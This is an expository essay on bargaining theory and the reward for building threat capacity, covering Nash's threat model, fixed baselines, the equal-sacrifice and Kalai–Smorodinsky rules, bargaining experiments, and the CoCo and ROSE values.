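# Designing settlements that remove the reward for building threat capacity

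## Why the capacity to threaten pays in a negotiation

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory and economics that studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but want to divide the gain differently. An employer and a union bargain over wages, two governments over a tariff, and states and companies may come to bargain over the wealth that advanced AI produces. The terms they reach depend partly on how each would fare if the talks failed. Each party therefore has a reason to build the means to do well without an agreement, or to make the other side do badly without one. Strike funds, warships and missiles can serve these purposes, and they can improve a party's terms even if it never uses them.

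Building the capacity to threaten is expensive, and when both sides do it, much of the effect cancels out. Since at least the Washington Naval Conference of 1921, governments have tried to write settlements that remove the reward for building it, and theorists have since proposed others. The difficulty is easiest to see in the standard model of bargaining, where the reward for being able to do harm can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

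### The bargaining problem and the equal split

The model goes back to the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way. He described their situation by the outcomes they could reach together and the outcome if they do not cooperate at all, giving each outcome a numerical value for each person. Economists call the outcome without cooperation the disagreement point, or the threat point. Each side's fallback is its payoff at that point, which is what it gets if the two reach no settlement. The surplus is whatever a settlement yields beyond the sum of the two fallbacks.

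A side that can get 20 by walking away has no reason to accept 15, so it will refuse any settlement that gives it less than its actual fallback. This participation limit holds whatever principle the two sides use to divide the rest. Much of the difficulty in designing settlements arises because the limit depends on each side's actual fallback.

Nash asked which outcome two highly rational people, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes, would expect to reach, and he laid down four conditions for it. They would not settle on an outcome if another were better for both. If their positions were exactly alike, they would gain equally. If some of the outcomes they had passed over became unavailable, they would still make the same choice. Finally, changing the units in which one person's satisfaction is measured should not change the outcome, because those units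 are arbitrary. The only rule that meets all four conditions selects the outcome with the largest product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the outcome with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first outcome would give a product above 1. Available outcomes therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two people. If the whole square were available, the conditions about equal positions and waste would select (1, 1). Removing the parts of the square that were never available does not change that choice.

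Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine small objects between them and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On their own scales Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. These gains are in different units, so comparing them is meaningful only if both people value outcomes in money. In that case, Nash's rule gives each bargainer the same money profit.

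In symbols, if T is the total to divide and d₁ and d₂ are the fallbacks, then

side 1's share = d₁ + (T − d₁ − d₂)/2 = T/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Each side gets half the total, plus or minus half the difference between the fallbacks.

Some arguments for this rule do not depend on Nash's conditions. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two sides who take turns making offers and who want to agree either because delay hurts them or because the talks might break down. As those pressures became negligibly small, the outcome approached Nash's. A paper by the economist Rasmusen gives a simpler intuition for the even split, which is that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

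### When each side chooses its threat first

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so the worst either can do is decline to trade. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the theory to situations where threats can play a role, while still assuming that the two sides can talk and that any agreement between them is enforceable.

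*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes the two stages of the extended model. In the first, each side independently chooses a threat, which is the action (or lottery over actions) it will take if there is no deal. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. In the second, each side receives what Nash's 1950 solution gives it from that point. Each side therefore chooses its threat to improve its share of a deal, even though it won't need to carry out the threat if they reach one.

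Nash modelled the closing stage as a game in which both sides state a demand at the same moment. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for; otherwise both get the disagreement point. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the field, that almost any division is stable in this game. If one side is sure to demand 70 out of 100, the other can do no better than 30, provided that 30 beats its fallback. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that the sides are slightly unsure how much there is to divide.

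That small doubt is enough to determine the division. A side that raises its demand a little gains the increase if the demands are still compatible, and loses its whole gain over its fallback if they are not. When the two sides are dividing money, both face the same chance of success and the same rise in risk for each extra unit they demand. The demands therefore balance only when the two gains over fallback are equal, which is again the equal split of the surplus.

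In the opening stage, the two sides have directly opposed interests, because each unit one side gains in the final deal is a unit the other loses. Binmore and his co-authors report Nash's result that this contest over threats always has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

A side may threaten something it would never do for its own sake. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) includes an example in which the disagreement point from the threat game differs from the Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, the pair of actions that neither player would depart from on its own if no bargaining followed. Such threats can work because, in the formula above, the split depends only on the difference between the fallbacks. Suppose two sides with fallbacks of 20 are dividing 100, and one threatens an act that would lower its own fallback by 5 and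 its rival's by 15. The fallbacks become 15 and 5, and the split moves from 50–50 to 55–45 in favour of the side that made the threat.

If the rival refuses to give in, though, the threatener would rather not carry out the threat, because it would end up with 15 when it could have had 20. For this reason the survey warns that neither version of Nash's theory means much unless the threats are conditional commitments, acts that a side has bound itself to carry out if there is no deal. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) examines how a side can bind itself, mostly through examples of people deliberately giving up their own freedom of action. A union leadership stirs up its members until it could not accept a lower wage even if it wanted to. A government sends negotiators whom the legislature has restricted by law. A man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is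 more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling thought such commitments were hard to establish, which is a fair objection to reading Nash's 1953 model literally.

Abreu and Pearce (2007) found a partial answer by letting the negotiation run over time. In their model, the two sides' actions affect each other while they bargain, as two countries' trade policies do before they sign a treaty. Each side also thinks there is a small chance that the other will follow a fixed plan whatever happens. A side can then secure very nearly its payoff from Nash's threat model by always demanding that share, accepting nothing less, and carrying out the threatened action until the other gives in. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) report that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated play than in Nash's one-off game.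 For example, a country that is already blockading the other during the talks does not have to convince it that a blockade would follow if the talks failed.

### What arming earns in an example with 100 units

In this invented example, two sides have 100 units to divide, and each has a fallback of 20, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. The surplus from agreeing is 60. They split it equally, so each side gets 20 plus 30, or 50.

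Now suppose each side can arm before the talks, meaning that it spends resources on threat capacity. This capacity raises a side's share by making the other side worse off without a settlement, whether or not it is ever used. Spending 6 raises a side's own fallback by 10 and lowers its rival's by 10, though never below 0. If one side arms, the fallbacks change from 20 each to 30 and 10. The surplus is still 60, so the shares are 60 and 40, and the armed side has 54 after subtracting the 6 it spent. If both arm, the fallbacks stay at 20 each, and each side gets 50 minus the 6 it spent, or 44.

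| | Fallbacks | Shares of the 100 | Left after paying for arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side arms | 20 and 20 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Only the first side arms | 30 and 10 | 60 and 40 | 54 and 40 |
| Both sides arm | 20 and 20 | 50 and 50 | 44 and 44 |

Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. Against an unarmed rival it gets 54 instead of 50, and against an armed one it gets 44 instead of 40. So both arm, and each ends up 6 worse off than if neither had, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Together they lose 12 of the 100 units, even though neither has made a mistake or suffered any of the threatened harm.

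In this example, half of the armed side's gain comes from its own higher fallback and half from its rival's lower one. If spending 6 units only raised its own fallback by 10, its share would rise by 5, so it would not spend them. The spending is worthwhile only because it also lets the armed side harm its rival, which adds another 5 to its share.

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) tests how closely people follow this arithmetic. At universities in Paris and Tokyo, 210 people, nearly all students, took part in a series of two-person negotiations. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they then sold to the experimenters for cash, and they could chat and make offers freely. The experimenters varied how many hens each person would receive if the pair failed to agree. Settlements moved less with these fallbacks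 than Nash's rule implies, and the rule predicted the deals poorly. The most common deal gave both people equal earnings. This suggests that the reward for arming is smaller than the formula implies, at least among people who can see each other's earnings. But the stakes were small, and the fallbacks came with a randomly assigned role. Nobody had built up a fallback at the other's expense, as governments do when they arm, so the experiment is weak evidence that governments would show the same restraint.

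### Three designs for a settlement

A settlement can try to stop the waste of building threat capacity in three ways. One is to divide the gain using a disagreement point fixed at an earlier state of affairs. The parties agree to measure each side's share from this baseline, which they define by a date, a stock or a formula, and anything a side builds afterwards does not count.

A designer can also change the division rule, which turns the facts of a bargaining problem into shares. The equal split gives full weight to the difference in fallbacks. Other rules, such as equal sacrifice and the one Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), respond to it in other ways. The rule also affects which threats players choose. In *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, groups of players choose joint threats and a "settlement function"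 then determines the outcome, so one can ask which threats they would choose under any given function. If a designer finds a rule that gives threats little weight, players have less to gain from arming, and the designer does not have to forbid it.

The remaining approach leaves the demands as they are and reduces the damage when talks fail and threats are carried out. One such device is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. It does not address the 4 units that tempt each side to arm in the example.

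Each design needs the agreement of the party with the most to lose from it. A side that is already better armed, or expects to be, may object to a baseline or rule that removes its advantage. If the parties know a baseline is coming, they have a reason to compete over where it will be set.

### What a refusal does to a fixed baseline

A baseline of 20 and 20 works well in the example, up to a point. The parties agree to divide the 100 as if their fallbacks were still 20 and 20, whatever either of them builds, so each gets 50. A side that spends 6 on arms still gets 50 and ends with 44, so the reward for arming is gone. Its actual fallback is now 30, but that is well below 50, so it has no reason to walk out.

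The settlement can fail when one side arms on a larger scale. Suppose it spends 21 at the same rate, 6 for every 10 units of fallback. Its own fallback rises by 35, to 55, and its rival's falls to 0. It refuses the agreed share of 50 because it can now get more with no settlement. The share set by the baseline is below the participation limit, and the original agreement can prevent the refusal only if it also changes what the armed side would actually receive by refusing.

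The rival would still much rather have a deal than nothing, so it could concede exactly what it must, 55, and keep 45. After subtracting the 21 it spent on arming, the armed side would have 34, far less than the 50 it would have had unarmed. Alternatively, the refusal could cancel the baseline, and the two would go back to splitting the surplus from their actual fallbacks. The surplus is now 45, so the armed side gets 55 plus half of that, or 77.5, and the rival gets 22.5. After its costs, the armed side has 56.5, which is more than the 50 it would have had unarmed.

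If a refusal brings back the ordinary split, the armed side needs a fallback of only just over 50, not 55. Reaching it takes a little over 18 units of spending and leaves the armed side with almost 57. With no baseline, the most a side could have made by arming alone against an unarmed rival was 58, by spending 12. A baseline that collapses on refusal therefore removes hardly any of the reward, and a side that wants the reward has to spend half as much again to get it. If the rival concedes only the fallback, arming at this price is not worthwhile until a side can lift its fallback above 95 of the 100 units, which leaves little to negotiate about.

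Bargaining theorists have studied the closely related question of how outside options affect a settlement. In the survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, "failure to agree" can mean that a party leaves for its best alternative, that an outside event ends the talks, or that the talks drag on. In the model with alternating offers, the disagreement point depends on the last two, which determine what each side gets while it waits and what it risks by waiting. The option of leaving, or outside option, has no effect unless it is worth more than the share that party would otherwise get. In that case the party gets the value of its option and the other side keeps the rest. Two equally patient sides who get nothing while they wait will split 100 evenly if one of them could leave with 20, 30 or 49. If it could leave with 55, they will settle on 55 and 45.

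A threat to leave for 55 is believable only against offers below 55. A demand for 77.5 backed by the same threat is a bluff, because the armed side would do better to accept 56 than to leave. But this argument applies only to harm that begins when somebody walks out. If the armed side can hurt its rival while the talks continue, as a strike or a blockade does, its capacity moves the disagreement point, and the two sides again split the surplus from there.

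Experiments give the outside-option argument some support. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested it in the laboratory against the older approach of treating outside options as the disagreement point, and the argument's predictions did well by comparison. In the negotiations over virtual hens, the "deal-me-out" theory's predictions were closest to the deals on average. It predicts an equal split unless someone's fallback is higher than an equal share, in which case that person gets just the fallback. In the example, that gives 55 and 45.

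In 5 of Navarro and Veszteg's 12 set-ups, equal division gave one person less than their fallback, yet a fair number of pairs agreed to it. People gave up as much as 44% of their fallback for the sake of equality, but rarely 62% or more. A side with a fallback of 55 that accepted 50 would give up about 9%, so students in a laboratory might well have accepted. People therefore observe the participation limit a little less strictly than theory predicts, but such generosity from a heavily armed state would be a very weak basis for a settlement.

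The theory is also less settled than the figure of 55 suggests. The survey notes that small changes in the order of moves can upset it. If a party can leave straight after the other side refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final. In some equilibria the other side believes this, and in others it does not. If the other side believes it, the armed side could get well over 55. The survey also mentions work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, on a model that is not strictly comparable, which reached very different conclusions about outside options. The survey calls the discrepancy worrying.

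Schelling's essay suggests how a designer might reduce the reward for arming. After the arming, every division that gives the armed side between 55 and 100 is better for both sides than no deal, and logic alone does not pick one. A rival that has visibly bound itself to concede only the armed side's fallback of 55 has chosen the end of the range that suits it. A treaty clause or a domestic law could bind the rival, if the armed side knows that nobody can change it in time. Schelling also describes how such a commitment can fail. A house buyer bets a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, which forces the seller's hand. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. A clause that limits concessions is vulnerable in the same way if the armed side can put pressure on the people with the power to amend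 it.

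## Three division rules compared by how much arming they cause

A settlement can reduce the reward for arming by dividing the gain with a rule that responds less to fallbacks than the equal split does. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) compared three division rules by how much arming they cause. They assumed that the two sides cannot write an enforceable contract about how much they arm, so the choice of rule is the only restraint on arming.

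### Guns, butter and disputed land

In their model, two sides claim the same piece of land. Each also has undisputed land and a stock of labour. A side can turn a unit of labour into a gun or use it to work its land and produce a consumption good, called butter. Land has diminishing returns, so each extra acre adds less butter than the one before. The guns could also represent legal fees before a trial, with going to court in place of fighting.

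Each side first decides how many guns to make, and cannot undo the decision. The two then either fight or divide the land. If they fight, the winner takes all the disputed land, and a side's chance of winning rises with its own guns and falls with its rival's. Each side's fallback is the amount of butter it would get on average from fighting. If they settle, they divide the land by a rule that both knew when choosing their guns.

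Both sides always have a reason to settle, even though fighting destroys nothing in this model. Land has diminishing returns, so a side would rather have 60% of it for certain than a 60% chance of all of it. The surplus from settling comes entirely from avoiding that gamble.

Guns change the fallbacks, but making them takes labour away from producing butter, so the two sides have less butter between them however they divide the land. In standard bargaining theory the total is fixed, so a rule that is better for one side is worse for the other. In this model one rule can be better for both sides by leading them to waste less labour on guns.

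### The three rules on a curved example

The rules use three numbers for each side. U is its fallback and V is its payoff from the settlement. W is its ideal payoff, the most it could get from a deal that gave its rival only the rival's fallback.

- Split-the-surplus: V₁ − U₁ = V₂ − U₂
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: (V₁ − U₁)/(W₁ − U₁) = (V₂ − U₂)/(W₂ − U₂)
- Equal sacrifice: W₁ − V₁ = W₂ − V₂

Split-the-surplus gives both sides the same gain over their fallbacks. Equal sacrifice leaves both sides short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount. Anbarci and colleagues trace equal sacrifice to game theorists' work on how the Talmud divides a bankrupt person's estate. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves each side the same fraction of the way from its fallback to its ideal payoff. With two sides, all three rules respect the participation limit.

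An invented example shows how differently the rules respond to arming. Two sides dispute 100 units of land, have no other land, and value x units at the square root of x. Winning all 100 units is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. If each side has an even chance of winning a fight, its fallback is worth 5, the same as getting 25 units for certain. Their positions are identical, so all three rules give each side 50 units.

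Now one side arms until its chance of winning is 60%. The fallbacks become 6 and 4.

Under split-the-surplus, the two payoffs must differ by 2, as the fallbacks do. Each side's payoff squared equals the units of land it gets, so the two squares must add up to 100. The payoffs are therefore 8 and 6, which gives the armed side 64 units and its rival 36.

Equal sacrifice makes both sides give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs. The rival would accept a share of at least 16 units, which are worth 4 to it, so the armed side's ideal is the remaining 84, worth about 9.17. The armed side would accept at least 36 units, so the rival's ideal is 64, worth 8. The ideals differ by about 1.17, so the final payoffs must too. The armed side's payoff is about 7.63 and the rival's 6.46, which gives the armed side about 58 units.

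Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the armed side's payoff can range from 6 to 9.17, and its rival's from 4 to 8. The rule puts each side about 57% of the way from its minimum to its maximum. This gives the armed side a payoff of about 7.79, which requires about 61 units.

The table also includes Nash's rule and a case in which one side is much stronger.

| Armed side's chance of winning | 50% | 60% | 80% |
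|---|---|---|---|
| Land worth as much to it as fighting | 25 | 36 | 64 |
| Its land under split-the-surplus | 50 | 64 | 88 |
| Its land under Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50 | 61 | 82 |
| Its land under Nash's rule | 50 | 61 | 82 |
| Its land under equal sacrifice | 50 | 58 | 76 |

Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule give almost the same results here. Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's rule out of their proofs because it was hard to compare with the others, but their simulations showed that it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

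### Why equal sacrifice leads to less arming

In the example, arming lowers the rival's fallback from 5 to 4. Split-the-surplus counts this drop in full, while equal sacrifice counts only its effect on the armed side's ideal payoff. The rival would now accept 16 units instead of 25, which adds 9 units to the armed side's ideal deal. Because that deal already gave the armed side 75 units, the extra 9 raise its payoff by only about 0.5. Similarly, the rise in the armed side's own fallback from 5 to 6 takes 11 units out of the rival's ideal deal and lowers the rival's ideal payoff by about 0.66. So a gap of 2 between the fallbacks produces a gap of only 1.17 between the ideal payoffs.

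Anbarci and colleagues' proof for two identical sides follows the same reasoning. Each side makes guns until the butter it gains from one more gun equals the butter it gives up to make it. Identical sides end up equally armed with half the land each under every rule, so they give up the same amount of butter for one more gun under all three. The land that gun would bring differs, with the most under split-the-surplus and the least under equal sacrifice, because an acre adds less butter to a side close to its ideal than to one close to its fallback. The amount under Kalai–Smorodinsky is a weighted average of the other two. In the example, the weight on equal sacrifice is about 57%, the fraction of the range from fallback to ideal that each side achieves.

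Arming is therefore highest under split-the-surplus, lower under Kalai–Smorodinsky and lowest under equal sacrifice. Payoffs rank in the opposite order, because each side gets half the land under every rule and a side that makes fewer guns has more labour left to work it.

The difference can decide whether arming is worthwhile. Suppose that raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% costs a side the equivalent of 10 units of land. The side would arm under split-the-surplus, where it gains 14 units, and under Kalai–Smorodinsky, where it gains about 11, but not under equal sacrifice, where it gains about 8. The gains are the same if its rival has already armed and it is raising its chance from 40% back to 50%. If arming cost only 5 units, both sides would arm under every rule. Equal sacrifice therefore reduces the reward for arming but does not remove it, and the reduction is only about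 a quarter compared with Nash's rule, which bargaining theorists have better reasons to expect in practice.

### With money, the three rules are the same

Equal sacrifice loses its advantage when the two sides are dividing money, or anything else that each values at a constant rate. In the earlier example with 100 units of money, one side's arming led to fallbacks of 30 and 10 and shares of 60 and 40. The ideal payoffs are 90 and 70. Each share is 30 below that side's ideal, so equal sacrifice selects the same shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does too, because each share is halfway between that side's fallback and its ideal.

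This happens whatever the numbers, because with a fixed total T, each side's ideal is T minus the other's fallback, so the ideals differ by exactly as much as the fallbacks do. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, point out that all the well-known bargaining solutions give the same result when the bargainers care only about their expected money.

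The choice among these rules therefore matters only when the parties are dividing something with diminishing returns and cannot make up for an uneven division with side payments. If the two sides in the land model could also pay each other in butter, they would do best to divide the land to produce the most butter and settle the rest in butter. All three rules would then give the same result. A designer who wanted to use the equal sacrifice rule to discourage arming would have to exclude side payments, which could make the settlement less valuable to both sides. Ignoring threats even when side payments are possible requires a different kind of rule, such as the ROSE value.

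### When one side is much stronger

Anbarci and colleagues had no general proof for unequal sides and instead simulated sides with different undisputed resources or technology. Equal sacrifice was still better for both sides unless they differed substantially. When they were very different, or the disputed land mattered little, sometimes no rule was best for both. Neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was ever best for both.

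A strong side might object to equal sacrifice. In the last column of the table, a side with an 80% chance of winning gets 88 units under split-the-surplus and 76 under equal sacrifice, so it would accept equal sacrifice only if the change saved it at least 12 units in arming costs. When the sides are similar in strength, neither has a larger share to lose, so both gain whatever they save on arming.

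The saving also depends on when the parties adopt the rule. A side that has already built its weapons cannot recover their cost, so equal sacrifice would reduce its share and save it nothing on those weapons. It might still agree if it expected an expensive arms race. A side whose strength comes from geography or a technological lead has even less to save. Equal sacrifice is therefore easiest to agree on before anyone has armed and while neither side knows it will be the stronger.

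The model also includes nothing that would force an armed side to keep to equal sacrifice. Anbarci and colleagues treat the rule as a norm that both sides already follow. They suggest that diplomats or strike negotiators who call threats unacceptable may be helping to keep such a norm visible, even if everyone involved is arming. This is a plausible reading of much diplomatic language, but the model leaves out how rivals would come to share the norm and what would happen to a side that broke it.

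None of the three rules needs a baseline date, so the parties have no reason to compete over one. They must still agree on each side's chance of winning, which the model assumes both know. If one side put its chance at 60% and the other put it at 50%, they would be 14 units apart under split-the-surplus and about 8 under equal sacrifice. A less sensitive rule narrows the disagreement but doesn't determine which estimate is right.

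With more than two parties, the voting rule also matters. Miller, Montero and Vanberg studied group bargaining in theory and in experiments, according to a University of Nottingham summary. When everyone has to agree, a party with a strong fallback can veto any deal that gives it less, and in theory its payoff rises with its fallback. When a majority is enough, the others may leave that party out because it demands more for its support, and it can end up worse off. Majority voting could therefore weaken the reward for arming, but only among parties that would accept being outvoted, which a heavily armed state might not.

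### When the two sides can trade

In *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017) asked how the comparison changes when peace also allows trade. In their model, two countries each have a stock of a resource such as oil or water. Each spends some of its stock on guns, and the countries then contest everything that is left. In a war, the winner takes everything and there is no trade. If the countries settle, they divide what is left by a rule, each produces its own good, and they trade at market prices.

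The gains from trade depend on how easily one country's good can replace the other's, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. In this model the elasticity is always above 1, and a lower value means the goods are more distinct and trade is worth more. At an elasticity of 2, a country is as well off with half the resource and a trading partner as with all of it and no partner. At 1.5, it is twice as well off with half and a partner as with all of it and no partner.

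When the elasticity is 2 or less, the countries do not arm at all under equal sacrifice. A country that could choose the division would leave its rival a good part of the resource, because it wants the rival's goods. If the two are equally armed, that division gives the rival more than the rival's fallback would. Each country's ideal payoff therefore does not depend on either fallback, so extra guns would not change the settlement.

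When the elasticity is above 2, a country's ideal is again the deal that just satisfies its rival, and arming returns. At an elasticity of 3, for example, each country in the model spends about 31% of its resource on guns under equal sacrifice, 37% under Nash's rule and 41% under split-the-surplus, compared with 50% if they expected a war. Under Nash's rule they always arm somewhat, however large the gains from trade.

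Split-the-surplus has a less predictable effect. If neither country has any guns, a country that makes a tiny number is certain to win a war and can use that to claim most of the resource. It would get all of the resource at an elasticity of 2 and eight-ninths at 1.5, and in both cases it would be exactly as well off as with half the resource and trade. Between those values it would be worse off, so neither country wants to be the first to arm. Below 1.5, trade is so valuable that even the rival's small share makes the claim worthwhile, and both countries arm.

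Even between 1.5 and 2, split-the-surplus has a second equilibrium in which both countries arm because each expects the other to. Garfinkel and Syropoulos's results therefore favour equal sacrifice over split-the-surplus. Of the three rules they studied, only equal sacrifice reliably brings arming to zero when gains from trade are large. It is also never worse than the other two rules for two equal countries.

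This does not contradict the result about money. The countries in this model trade goods at market prices, but the settlement includes no side payments, so the three rules still give different divisions.

The ranking also holds when one country starts out richer, as long as neither runs out of resources for guns. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the stronger side would consent, because in this model the richer country's whole stock goes into the disputed pool. In the land model, where large differences between the sides cause trouble, each side keeps its undisputed land whatever happens. Garfinkel and Syropoulos say the ranking is not obvious when one country is too poor to arm as much as it would like.

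They also warn that their case for peace assumes a single period, in which neither country can gain by starting a war, whatever the rule. If the dispute continues and the countries cannot commit to future divisions, a war that eliminates the rival would also remove the need to arm against it later. In related work, they found that war can then break out despite gains from trade, depending partly on how destructive it would be and how much the countries care about the future.

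### How far people respond to fallbacks

All these comparisons assume that people bargain as the rules predict. Navarro and Veszteg's experiment with virtual hens gave some reason to doubt this. When people divide money, theory predicts that a £1 change in either side's fallback will move the deal by 50p, and Anbarci and Feltovich measured how far real deals fall short of that.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, gave people randomly drawn fallback payoffs worth between 5% and 45% of the amount they were dividing. Both sides knew the amount and both fallbacks. In some sessions, both people made one demand at the same time, as in the closing stage of Nash's model. In others, they could exchange offers freely until time ran out. People responded to changes in the fallbacks about 40% as much as theory predicts with single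 demands and about 60% as much with free offers. This held in early and late rounds and when the researchers moderately changed the stakes. They showed that risk aversion could not explain the weak response, but a simple model in which people also care about each other's payoffs could.

One objection is that people may be reluctant to exploit an advantage they got by luck. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) therefore had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earn their fallbacks. For five minutes they used a key to convert strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15p to their fallback. One person in each pair had shorter strings, so the fallbacks were usually unequal. The pair then divided £10, either by making single demands or by exchanging offers for two minutes. In about a quarter of pairs, one person had earned a fallback of more than £5, so an equal split would have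 given them less than their fallback.

| How far deals and demands followed the fallbacks, as a share of what theory predicts | Single demands | Free offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above half | 27% | 67% |
| One fallback above half | 70% | 82% |

When neither person had a fallback above half, equal splits made up 54% of agreements reached by single demands and 42% of those reached by free offers. When one person had a fallback above half, the figures fell to 5% and 8%. Among pairs in the second case who agreed after exchanging offers, the response was 87% of the predicted amount, and the researchers could not rule out 100%.

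In the previous section's money example, a side spent 6 to raise its share by 10. If its share rose by only 67% of the predicted amount, it would gain 6.7, or just 0.7 after the cost of arming. At 27%, it would gain 2.7 and lose 3.3 overall. The custom of splitting equally therefore discourages threats among people of roughly similar strength, but it mostly fails once someone's fallback is worth more than an equal share, which is when a weaker party would need it most.

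Whether people earned their fallbacks seems to matter less. In *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, Feltovich (2019) compared assigned fallbacks with ones that people had earned by working. Anbarci and Feltovich, describing an earlier draft, report that people responded slightly more to earned fallbacks, and that the difference was statistically significant. As with the virtual hens, though, nobody in these experiments could lower the other person's fallback.

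In Clarke and Sopher (2017), *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, people chose between production and protection before they bargained, and if they failed to agree, a contest decided who took everything. Most people put more into preparing for disagreement than was worthwhile, yet many then compromised even when a contest would have earned them more. People may therefore use their threat capacity less than theory predicts but still build too much of it, so a settlement designer cannot assume that fair-minded deals will keep arming down.

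## The ROSE value, a division rule built to ignore threats

The ROSE value is a division rule meant to make threats count for less even when the two sides can pay each other, which is the case where equal sacrifice loses its advantage. The pseudonymous author Diffractor proposed it online in 2022 in response to the CoCo value, an older rule that greatly rewards having weapons.

### How the CoCo value rewards weapons

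Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, devised the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value for two players who can make side payments. Each player starts with half of the largest total that the two could earn together. Kalai and Kalai then imagine a contest in which each player tries only to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. The weaker player transfers to the stronger half of the lead that the stronger would have in this contest.

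In the example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between the airport, with 40 customers, and the beach, with 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| Profits of the first and second seller | Second at the airport | Second at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at the airport | 20 and 40 | 40 and 200 |
| First at the beach | 100 and 80 | 50 and 100 |

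The two sellers earn the most together, 240, when the first takes the airport and the second takes the beach, so each starts with 120. In the imagined contest both go to the beach, where the second seller finishes 50 ahead. The CoCo value moves half of that lead, 25, from the first seller to the second, which leaves them with 95 and 145. Starting from fallbacks of 50 and 100 and splitting the surplus equally gives the same shares. Kalai and Kalai note that, for two players who can pay each other, Nash's variable threats and several later rules all lead to this result.

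Now suppose the first seller acquires a device that it doesn't want to use, but that the second would pay $1,000 to keep from being used. No sensible deal involves using it, so the total stays at 240, but the first seller's lead in the imagined contest rises by 1,000. It can therefore demand an extra $500 for leaving the device alone, as Diffractor explains in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (2022).

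The CoCo value does exclude some threats. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one player chooses between an outcome worth 2 to each player and one that leaves the other with nothing. If the first player loses nothing by choosing the harmful outcome, the CoCo value gives it 3 and the other player 1. If it would lose more than the 2 that the other player would lose, each gets 2. A side that expects this rule therefore has a reason to look for ways to harm the other at little loss to itself.

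### The axiom that has to go

Kalai and Kalai proved that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. Diffractor traces the reward for weapons to one of these axioms, monotonicity in actions, under which a player can never gain by losing an option.

The game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, shows how an extra option can make a player worse off. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 6 and the swerver gets 0. If both swerve they get 2 each, and in a crash each loses 50. A driver whose car has no steering wheel will get 6, because any sensible opponent swerves. If somebody fits a wheel, the opponent can reasonably ask to toss a coin for who swerves, and the driver's expected payoff falls to 3.

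The same applies to threats. People might well pay a neighbour who was bound to hurt them, though nobody had chosen this. Under the axiom, that neighbour must do at least as well after gaining the ability to stop, so people would have to keep paying someone who could choose not to hurt them.

Kalai and Kalai have a good argument for keeping the axiom. Two neighbours share a lawn, and if exactly one of them waters it, that one gains 1 and the other gains 5. The CoCo value gives each of them 3, so the neighbour who doesn't water pays the other 2. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the CoCo value still gives each of them 3. A rule that instead had the other neighbour water without payment would give 5 to the one with the broken sprinkler, so both would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. Kalai and Kalai concede that the equal split is less reasonable if one person owns the lawn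 and the other merely likes looking at it.

### Fallbacks that each side would really carry out

Diffractor's first fix was to change the fallback. In the imagined contest, each side picks the act that hurts the other most because it expects the other to give in. Diffractor proposed using an equilibrium instead, in which each side's act is its best reply to the other's, so both would follow through if the talks failed. The two sides then split the surplus over this fallback equally.

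Diffractor preferred correlated equilibria, in which both players follow a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, and neither gains by departing from it. These are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium.

The repair changes nothing for the hot-dog sellers, since both would go to the beach anyway. It excludes the $1,000 device if using it costs even a little. But if using it costs nothing, pressing the button is as good a reply as not pressing it, so the harm occurs in some equilibria and not in others.

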